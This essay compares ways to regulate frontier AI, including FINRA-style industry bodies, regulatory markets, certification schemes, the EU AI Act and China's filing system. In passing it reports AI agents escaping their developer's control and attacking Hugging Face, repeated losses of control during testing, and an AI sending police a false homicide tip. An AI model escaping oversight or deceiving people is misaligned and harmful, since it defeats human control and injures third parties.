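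Silicon Valley Bank's collapse shows that examiners can find a problem and still fail to stop it. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and tried to take out another $100 billion the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had noticed several of its weaknesses but were slow to make the bank fix them. The bank had grown so fast that it hadn't yet taken the full stress test. The 2022 test would probably have missed the danger anyway, because it assumed that interest rates would stay near zero, and the bank's bonds had lost value because rates rose.

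Evaluators inside an AI company would get around the secrecy that makes developers hard to regulate. But a law would also have to specify what happens when a developer ignores their warnings, preferably with a deadline after which some activity must stop. The evaluators could also grow too close to the company. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its request and found that its staff deferred too much to the banks they supervised. AI evaluators might be even more tempted to defer, since a developer could offer them a much better-paid job.

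### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

The government can't easily match those salaries. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) avoids the difficulty because the industry pays for it. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members while a government agency supervises it. An American brokerage that deals with the public must normally join. The system then works as follows:

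1. FINRA drafts a rule and sends it to the SEC, which invites comments. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve or reject the rule, but can take up to 240.
2. FINRA inspects its members, visiting the riskier ones more often.
3. If inspectors find a violation and the firm won't settle, a panel made up of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry hears the case.
4. The panel can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it.
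5. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The penalties can be large. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, partly for giving customers false information.

Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, recalls that in 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. An early SEC chairman, William O. Douglas, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Congress soon let brokers who traded outside the exchanges regulate themselves too. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the private bodies' rules.

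A private body is attractive for supervising AI because it could hire engineers and update its tests quickly. It would lose much of that speed if a federal agency took 240 days to approve each new test.

### From a Treasury proposal to an auditor by New Year's Eve

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had proved effective, developers would have to go through it to release a model in the United States.

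Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Claims Journal's version of the report, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), says the plan was partly a response to complaints about the government's improvised restrictions on models such as Fable 5. Bloomberg's sources said the new body would report to the SEC, but *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) says it would report to a Treasury official. Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

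In mid-September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). President Trump had just written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But on 29 September he published an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI had signed, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*. In the voluntary accord, the companies promised internal controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight.

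A few days later the White House set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton used to chair the SEC, so he has experience supervising FINRA. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that Clayton would let the six companies set up their own regulator.

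The administration has been inconsistent about how voluntary the accord is. In October the task force told developers to report incidents, as Stan (2026) describes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Anthropic had disclosed that its AI sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, quote the task force's warning that reporting such incidents and repairing the damage "is not optional". But a developer that refused would be breaking a voluntary accord, not a federal reporting statute, so it is unclear what penalty it would face.

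In early December the White House added dates. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that checks compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

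An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and the company would then write those standards. This arrangement lacks most of what makes FINRA effective, because a developer doesn't have to join, nobody has to approve its rules, and nobody can fine it. A common rulebook would be an improvement, but if six competitors write one by themselves, they may have to defend it in an antitrust case.

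### Letting developers choose their regulator

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a system with several private regulators instead of one. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that the government set target results, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these companies and obey its rules. Competition for customers would give the regulators a reason to invent cheaper and better ways of checking models. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short. England has a somewhat similar system for lawyers, in which a national board oversees several approved regulators and some law firms can choose between them.

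Dean Ball suggested a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer could ask a licensed private body to certify that it meets the body's safety standards. In return, people harmed when a customer misused the developer's model couldn't sue the developer in tort. If the government withdrew a body's licence for doing its job badly, every developer that body had certified would lose the protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax bodies.

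Suppose a developer called Cedar has trained an agent that can write working attacks on hospital software, and wants to release it in March.

| | Government supervision, as in the SAFE draft | A FINRA for AI, as Hassabis proposes | Regulatory market | Ball's certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Cedar have to take part? | Yes | Not at first, but later it must | Yes, but it chooses its regulator | No |
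| Who tests the agent? | Government evaluators inside Cedar | One industry-funded body | The regulator that Cedar has hired | The private body that Cedar has asked to certify it |
| What if Cedar won't fix the problem? | The Commerce Secretary can block the release | Once the system is compulsory, Cedar can't release the agent in the United States | Cedar loses its regulator's approval and must satisfy another one | Cedar loses its certificate but can still release the agent |
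| If a customer uses the agent to attack a clinic, can the clinic sue Cedar? | Yes, if Cedar was careless | Yes, if Cedar was careless | Yes, if Cedar was careless | Generally not, if Cedar was certified |

Ball's version is the easiest for a developer to accept, but the clinic would lose its claim even if a careful court would have found Cedar negligent, and it had no say in which body certified the agent. It would be fairer to protect certified developers only against punitive damages, or only up to a certain sum. Developers who prefer to risk being sued would also stay outside the scheme, and they may well be the least careful ones.

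Two other bills before Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under MONITOR, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. Like the SAFE draft, both would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and neither would override stronger state laws.

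### Rating agencies and the trouble with rare disasters

Credit rating agencies show what can go wrong when a company chooses and pays the firm that judges it. Before 2008, banks paid these agencies to rate securities made from bundles of mortgages, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could go to another. American regulators had built the ratings into their rules, so a top rating also made a security easier to sell. According to the official inquiry into the crisis, one agency, Moody's, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its highest rating in 2006.

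Cedar could likewise look for the private regulator that asked the fewest questions. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice and withdraw that regulator's licence. This works for common accidents such as car crashes, but not for rare ones. Suppose a good regulator's clients each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, and a bad regulator's clients a 5% chance. If each regulator has three clients, the chance that it gets through three years without an accident is

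good regulator: 0.99⁹ ≈ 91%

bad regulator: 0.95⁹ ≈ 63%

The bad regulator will therefore probably have a perfect record after three years. In AI, three years is a very long time.

Officials would do better to count smaller failures that happen more often. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control during testing would tell them much more than the absence of a catastrophe. But a private regulator that earns its living from OpenAI has little reason to search hard for the eighty-first, so the government would need its own inspectors to repeat some of the tests. Even honest inspectors might struggle, because models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

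### When the brokers' regulator looked away

A single regulator doesn't have to compete for clients, but its members can still influence it. In the early 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at $20.25 and immediately sold them at $20 lost $250, instead of the $125 that a gap of one-eighth would have cost.

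After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the best-known shares began to use odd eighths almost immediately. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had known about the pattern for years without properly investigating it, and that the dealers had too much influence over their own regulator. The association had to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement and give people from outside the industry a majority on its board. The dealers later paid investors about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit.

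The scandal is a warning about industry-run regulators, but the government was eventually able to force reforms because the SEC already had power over the association and anyone with the trading records could spot the missing eighths. Outsiders have no comparable records of what AI developers do in their laboratories.

The rule requiring a public majority on FINRA's board may not last either. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority again, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), an article on the small news site Bureaucracy Times.

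An AI regulator would be easier to influence than FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms and is hardly affected by losing one. If six AI companies funded their regulator equally, it would lose a sixth of its income by expelling any of them.

### Can Congress give a private body this much power?

American courts are suspicious when private organisations use government power. FINRA tried to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, which would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review the case. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington found that this was probably unconstitutional, because Congress can let a private body help a government agency but can't let that body make the final decision.

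The body that polices American horse racing has had similar trouble. Congress set it up in 2020 under the Federal Trade Commission. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the commission had too little control over the body's rules, and Congress quickly amended the law. In 2024 the same court ruled against the body's enforcement powers, while two other appeals courts upheld the system. In 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider their cases.

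A private AI regulator that could keep a model off the market would face the same challenge, with billions of dollars at stake. Frazier thinks this gives Congress a difficult choice, because the regulator can act quickly only if officials leave it alone, but courts will allow it to act only if officials can overrule it.

Frazier would therefore create several small bodies. One for hacking risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks might answer to the health department. The bodies would develop tests and audit developers, but only a government agency could impose a penalty or stop a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide which models were powerful enough to need testing and set a minimum standard for the tests.

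The plan makes good use of agencies that already understand viruses or computer networks. It works less well for an agent that escapes its developer's control, because no existing agency specialises in that. The cybersecurity body might have handled the attack on Hugging Face, for example. It would have understood intrusions, but perhaps not why a model fails to follow its instructions. A developer with one general-purpose model would also have to satisfy each body separately.

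Speed may also be less of a problem than it seems. A court is much more likely to object to a permanent ban that a private body imposes alone than to a two-week delay while an agency reviews the body's findings. Congress could set such a deadline by law, and Frazier recommends something similar.

### Should industry go first?

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could play a narrow part in governing AI but insists that it must never be the whole system. Steele fears that policymakers will lock in rules that benefit a few established companies and their investors.

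The writers at the Council on Foreign Relations are more hopeful, though they share some of these concerns. They compare evaluators funded by the AI companies they evaluate to the credit rating agencies before 2008. They propose that the people who decide what "safe" means take no money from AI companies, while the companies could pay for shared testing equipment. They also want guaranteed access to models, since each developer now decides what outsiders may see. Unlike FINRA itself, a FINRA for AI would be a prime target for foreign spies, because it would have early access to every leading model.

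Nguyen would also include other members, such as banks and hospitals that use AI, and public-interest groups. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or complain to a government overseer. That would help the public learn about disagreements, but the members couldn't stop a weak standard because they would have no votes.

The two sides differ mainly on what should come first. The supporters would let the industry start now and add legal powers later, while Steele wants public rules in place around it first. Financial history supports Steele's view, because the securities industry started with self-regulation in 1934 and Congress took 41 years to give the SEC the stronger powers it turned out to need. Starting voluntarily might still be sensible if the alternative were nothing, because the tests would be ready when Congress acted. But developers could also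 cite the voluntary system as a reason for Congress not to act.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, distrusts both the companies and the government. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which in his reading puts every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under the president's control. A president could then order an AI regulator to be lenient with a friendly company or to punish a critic. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that concern plausible.

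Gadinis's alternative comes from accounting. In 1973 professional bodies of accountants set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was run like a club. The SEC refused to recognise its standards until it changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's full-time members gave up their jobs at other firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the foundation, which oversees the board, but the regulators don't write the standards. Gadinis wants a similar board for AI, plus auditors to check that each developer has met the standards.

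An independent board would improve on the White House accord, under which each company writes its own standards. It could also survive a change of president. But governments can still influence an independent board. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the European Union pressed the accounting board to let banks avoid reporting some losses, and the board changed its rules within days, without its usual public consultation.

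Accountants have centuries of practice at counting money, but there is not yet an agreed way to measure whether an AI model is safe. A board setting audit standards for AI developers would have to start with things an auditor can check, such as whether a developer monitored its tests around the clock and kept the logs.

Listed American companies follow accounting standards because the law requires them to publish audited accounts, and the SEC can take them to court if the accounts are false. After the Enron fraud, Congress decided that accountants could no longer be trusted to inspect each other and created a new body, overseen by the SEC, to inspect them. A standards board for AI would also need a government agency to enforce its standards, and the president would control that agency.

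## Do legal rules work when moved to a new field or country?

A legal transplant is a rule or institution that moves from one country or field of law to another. An AI standards board modelled on the accountants' board would be an example. Comparative lawyers, who compare the laws of different countries, have argued for half a century about whether transplants work.

### Kidneys and carburettors

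The legal historian Alan Watson thought that law normally grows by borrowing. Much of Western Europe, for example, adopted large parts of Roman law centuries after the Roman Empire had fallen there. As Teubner (1998) explains in *Legal Irritants*, Watson reasoned that lawyers would rather copy an existing rule than invent one because they have to argue from authority. Watson also saw the successful movement of rules between very different societies as a sign that law develops largely apart from politics and the economy. Teubner accepts much of this but replies that lawmakers usually borrow because of pressure from outside the law.

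In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, Kahn-Freund (1974) placed most borrowed laws somewhere between a carburettor, which can be expected to work when moved to another car, and a transplanted kidney, which the new body may reject. Montesquieu had thought in the eighteenth century that climate, religion and customs tied laws to their own countries. Kahn-Freund believed that these mattered much less now that industrial countries had become so alike, but that politics mattered more. A rule may depend, for example, on whether ministers answer to parliament or on how strong the trade unions are.

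Divorce law moved easily from Australia and New Zealand to England, although few subjects are closer to religion and custom. Labour law did not move so well. Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971 borrowed heavily from the United States, where a union and an employer usually signed a detailed agreement for one plant. British bargaining was more continuous and relied on unwritten custom. The act presumed that written agreements were binding contracts unless they included a statement to the contrary, so unions and employers routinely added one. Parliament repealed the act in 1974.

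By Kahn-Freund's test, it was easy for New York to copy much of California's law on frontier developers, because both states have an elected attorney general to enforce it and the same companies lobby in both. It would be harder to copy the European Commission's AI Office in Washington, where the office would probably answer to the president.

Legrand, in *A Impossibilidade de “Transplantes Jurídicos”*, the Portuguese translation of a 1997 article, argues that legal rules cannot be transplanted from one country to another. In his view, a rule consists of its words and the meaning lawyers give them, which comes from their country's legal culture. Lawyers elsewhere who copy the words give them a new meaning and so end up with a different rule. Teubner objects that this makes it hard to explain why so many rules have moved quickly and smoothly between Western countries. A borrowed rule can also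 succeed even if its meaning changes. A legislature that borrows from fraud law wants developers to lie less, and it may not care whether its judges reason as judges did where the rule came from.

Teubner calls a borrowed rule an "irritant" because the rule unsettles the law around it and is itself changed in the process. His example is a 1993 European directive that brought good faith into British consumer contracts. German judges and professors had spent most of a century building an elaborate system of duties on that idea. British judges had called it "unworkable in practice", and Teubner expected them to develop looser rules for particular relationships, such as landlord and tenant. A directive meant to make European law more uniform would then create new differences. He also expected rules closely tied to something outside the law, such as the way a country's companies do business, to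 be harder to move.

If Britain and Germany both required them to apply their safety frameworks in good faith, developers might face different demands from each country's courts. Legislators who wanted the same result in both countries would have to spell out the main duties, such as reporting every escape from a test.

### Evidence from 49 countries

*Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) tests whether the way a country first received foreign law affects how well its legal system works today. It sorts 49 countries into three groups.

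| Group | Number | Reason for inclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origins | 10 | The country developed its formal law mainly at home | France |
| Receptive transplants | 11 | The country adapted foreign law to local conditions, or its people already knew the basic principles | Japan, which compared foreign codes and left room for local custom |
| Unreceptive transplants | 28 | Neither of these applied | Colombia, which copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly |

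They then combined five survey ratings from 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from 0 to 10, into one measure of how well the law worked:

legality = 0.381J + 0.578R + 0.503C + 0.347E + 0.384K

Here J is the efficiency of the courts, R is the rule of law and C is the absence of corruption. E and K are higher where the government is less likely to seize property or go back on contracts. A country with perfect ratings would score about 21.9.

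Unreceptive transplants scored about 3 points lower than the other countries, or 70% of a standard deviation. This estimate controls for a country's legal family (English, French, German or Scandinavian) and for membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Countries in the French family scored 2.1 points lower, or 48% of a standard deviation, and the other families didn't differ detectably. Receptive transplants did as well as the origin countries. With a second set of ratings, from 1997–98, the gap was 87% of a standard deviation for unreceptive transplants and 35% for the French family.

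The estimated effect on income was large, but it came only through the quality of the legal system. According to the model, Colombia's income per head in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400 if the country had adapted the law it received.

Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21, so it is hard to separate the effect of reception from the effects of other things rich countries share. Conquest also changed more than the law, so colonies may have weak courts for other reasons. The classification depends on judgments about whether each country adapted its law or merely copied it. Berkowitz and colleagues reclassified several doubtful cases, including Mexico and the United States, and got much the same results. But Bakardjieva Engelbrekt points out that even assigning countries to legal families is difficult.

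The study also covers whole legal systems, most of them adopted before 1950, so it can't predict whether a single rule about AI will work. Its more useful contribution is its explanation that people who understand a law use it and then want good courts to enforce it. Berkowitz and colleagues therefore suggest borrowing from a country with a similar legal heritage, or spending heavily on training before the law takes effect. Illinois, for example, won't require audits of frontier developers until 2028, and auditors could use the time to learn how to do them.

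Countries don't necessarily borrow the laws that would suit them best. Spamann's *Contemporary Legal Transplants* (2009) found that legal families still influenced how laws spread from the leading legal systems to other countries after colonial rule ended. A country choosing an AI law may likewise copy a familiar one before anyone knows whether it works.

### The law of the horse

Rules also move between fields of law. Peukert recounts that in the late eighteenth century, Western European law extended the idea of property from land and goods to intellectual property. Two centuries later, American lawyers argued about whether the internet needed its own law or whether existing law was enough.

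The federal judge Frank Easterbrook argued in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996) that existing law was enough for the internet. He thought students would understand cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them better by studying contract and tort than by taking a course on horses. He added that lawyers are bad at predicting technology and still hadn't settled how copyright applied to photocopiers.

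He wanted lawmakers to make rights clear and easy to trade, so that people could correct any mistakes by bargaining. For example, authors who have the right to distribute their work online can still give it away, but if the law denies them that right, they can't easily buy it from millions of readers.

Writers who sued Anthropic over pirated books won a large settlement under ordinary copyright law, which supports Easterbrook's view. But people can bargain only if they know whom to bargain with. Hugging Face couldn't have negotiated in advance with OpenAI about agents that neither company expected to escape. Easterbrook was also less hostile to new institutions than his title suggests. He proposed auctions for internet addresses and a technical standard that would let each file carry its own copying terms, ideas fairly similar to Hadfield's registers of models and agents.

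In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) replied that the internet could teach lawyers something about law in general. People's behaviour depends on the law, social norms, prices and what Lessig calls architecture, meaning what the physical world or a piece of software makes possible. A ban on selling pornography to children works much better in shops than online, although its wording is the same, because a shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child and a website operator can't. Lawmakers can change the ban or the architecture, for example by encouraging browsers that send websites a signal when the user is a child.

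Lessig also warned that people may not notice a rule built into software. If a chat room admits only 23 people, users may assume the technology can't handle more, when in fact a programmer chose the number. Such rules are harder to detect in AI, because when a model refuses a request, the customer often can't tell whether the law required the refusal, the developer wanted it, or the training produced it by accident.

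Easterbrook's advice is good for disputes in which the victim knows what happened and whom to sue. Lessig's is better for an attack by an anonymous agent, because tort law may not be enough without a change to the software, such as the traceable identities that Hadfield proposes.

### Europe puts AI under product safety law

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to move an old body of law into AI. Hadfield notes that the original proposal, from 2021, followed the familiar methods of product safety law and concentrated on how people would use each system. European law deals with a product such as a lift or a toy in roughly four steps:

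1. The manufacturer checks the product for dangers, usually against published standards.
2. It writes a technical file and, for riskier products, gets an outside body to check its work.
3. It puts the "CE" mark on the product and sells it.
4. National inspectors check products on the market and can order a recall.

This works reasonably well for software that ranks job applicants, because the manufacturer can test how accurately and fairly the software ranks them. It doesn't work for a general-purpose model, because the same model might also write computer code. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators rewrote the bill late in the process to add duties for such models.

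| Product safety law | The AI Act's rules for the most capable models |
|---|---|
| The risk depends mainly on the product's intended use | The law presumes a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations |
| Published standards show how to comply | A voluntary code of practice does this until standards are ready |
| For many products, a foreign manufacturer needs somebody in the EU who answers to officials | A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU |
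| National authorities inspect products | The European Commission supervises developers through its AI Office |
| Officials can order a recall | The Commission can order one too |

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list the main additions in *From Principles to Rules*: developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. A rule that prescribed one training method would be easier to enforce than these broad duties, but it could soon be out of date and might encourage developers to follow its wording without reducing risk. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles and close supervision, then adding detailed rules as officials learn more. The act roughly follows that approach, because most of the detail is in the code of practice, which is easier to revise than a statute.

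The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short a time to show whether these powers make models safer. But the Hugging Face attack has already exposed a weakness in the text.

The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This makes sense in product safety law: if a prototype toaster catches fire, it damages the laboratory, and the rules on workplace safety and fire insurance cover that damage. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were also prototypes, but they could reach other companies' computers.

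The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", so the Commission could argue that agents loose on the internet were operating in the real world. OpenAI could reply that the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to collect data on how a system performs its intended job. Under that reading, the act covers a developer that carefully tries out an agent in a hospital, but not one that accidentally loses control of one.

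The Commission also argues that the drafters can't have meant every duty to wait until the model goes on sale. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before training is finished. Legislators could end the dispute by requiring developers to report serious incidents from the start of training.

### China's registers

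China adapted its controls on online information to cover AI. Its websites have needed a licence or a government filing since 2000. In 2022 it extended this approach to the algorithms that choose what people see online. A company whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to file details within ten working days of launch. From August 2023, public chatbots that could have the same kind of influence also needed a security assessment. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed their filings.

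The tests focus mainly on what a chatbot tells the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The first category of unacceptable answers is content that violates "core socialist values". Officials can delay a chatbot's release until they accept the filing, so the system works more like a licence than like the confidential register that Hadfield proposes.

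China moved quickly because it already had an internet regulator with staff and powers, and companies were used to obeying it. Its chatbot rules took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, while the European Commission couldn't enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models until almost four years after the release. But the Chinese rules kept the older system's purpose of regulating public internet services. They don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so they probably wouldn't cover an experimental agent that escaped, though laws against hacking would still apply.

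Chinese rules may have effects abroad even if no foreign legislature copies them. *From Legal Transplants to Policy Irritants*, an article in the American Journal of Comparative Law about China's economic expansion, argues that research on legal transplants does little to explain this kind of legal change. Downloadable models could be an example, since a French company that runs a Chinese model may also get the refusals that the developer trained into it to satisfy Chinese officials. Lessig's warning applies here because the company's customers would have no obvious way to learn where the refusals came from.

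### When does old law help?

Existing law is available immediately. California took only four months to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A new AI statute would have taken longer to write, and the first judges to apply it would have had no earlier cases to follow. But a lawsuit takes much longer to finish than to file, as the FTC's case against Meta shows.

Tested legal concepts can last a long time if they aren't tied to a particular technology. "Reasonable care" worked for barges and can work for AI agents, because a court can expect more of a developer as better monitoring becomes available. This flexibility also makes rulings harder to predict. For example, the two California judges who decided for Anthropic and Meta on AI training disagreed about the extent to which AI-written books would count as harm to authors. A lawyer could have predicted more confidently that downloading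 millions of pirated books would cause legal trouble, because it was much more similar to earlier cases.

Old law can also have more legitimacy than a rule written for one company. OpenAI can't easily complain that California has singled it out when the state's ban on misleading practices applies to every trade. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a counterexample. The government excluded the company under a 2018 statute that Congress had passed amid worries about Russian and Chinese technology. By using that statute against an American company that had refused a contract term, the government avoided asking Congress for a new power, and so avoided a public debate about whether it should have one.

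Some objections to old law also apply to new law. The Commission can have a dangerous model switched off if it runs only on its developer's computers, but neither a recall order nor a lawsuit will retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Only a rule that applies before release can prevent that harm, and only if officials recognise the danger in time.

Foreign developers are also hard to reach under either kind of law. The AI Act's requirement to appoint a representative gives European officials a contact, but a developer with no staff or property in Europe could ignore the requirement and any fine. Officials would have more success enforcing rules against the European companies that use the developer's model, just as Hadfield's proposed register places a duty on buyers.

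Secret evidence is easier to deal with, because legislators can add new powers to an old rule. A power to test models, like the Commission's, would strengthen a fraud or negligence case without changing the definition of either.

A misleading analogy can do more damage, because a court may use it to choose which law applies before anyone examines the evidence. In the Character.AI case, the teenager's mother called the chatbot a defective product, while the company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, like the dialogue in a film. The first comparison would make the company responsible for a dangerous design, and the second could have ended the case. The judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

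Legislators can guard against this by checking whether the facts that made the old rule sensible are still true, a check that Europe's research exemption would have failed.
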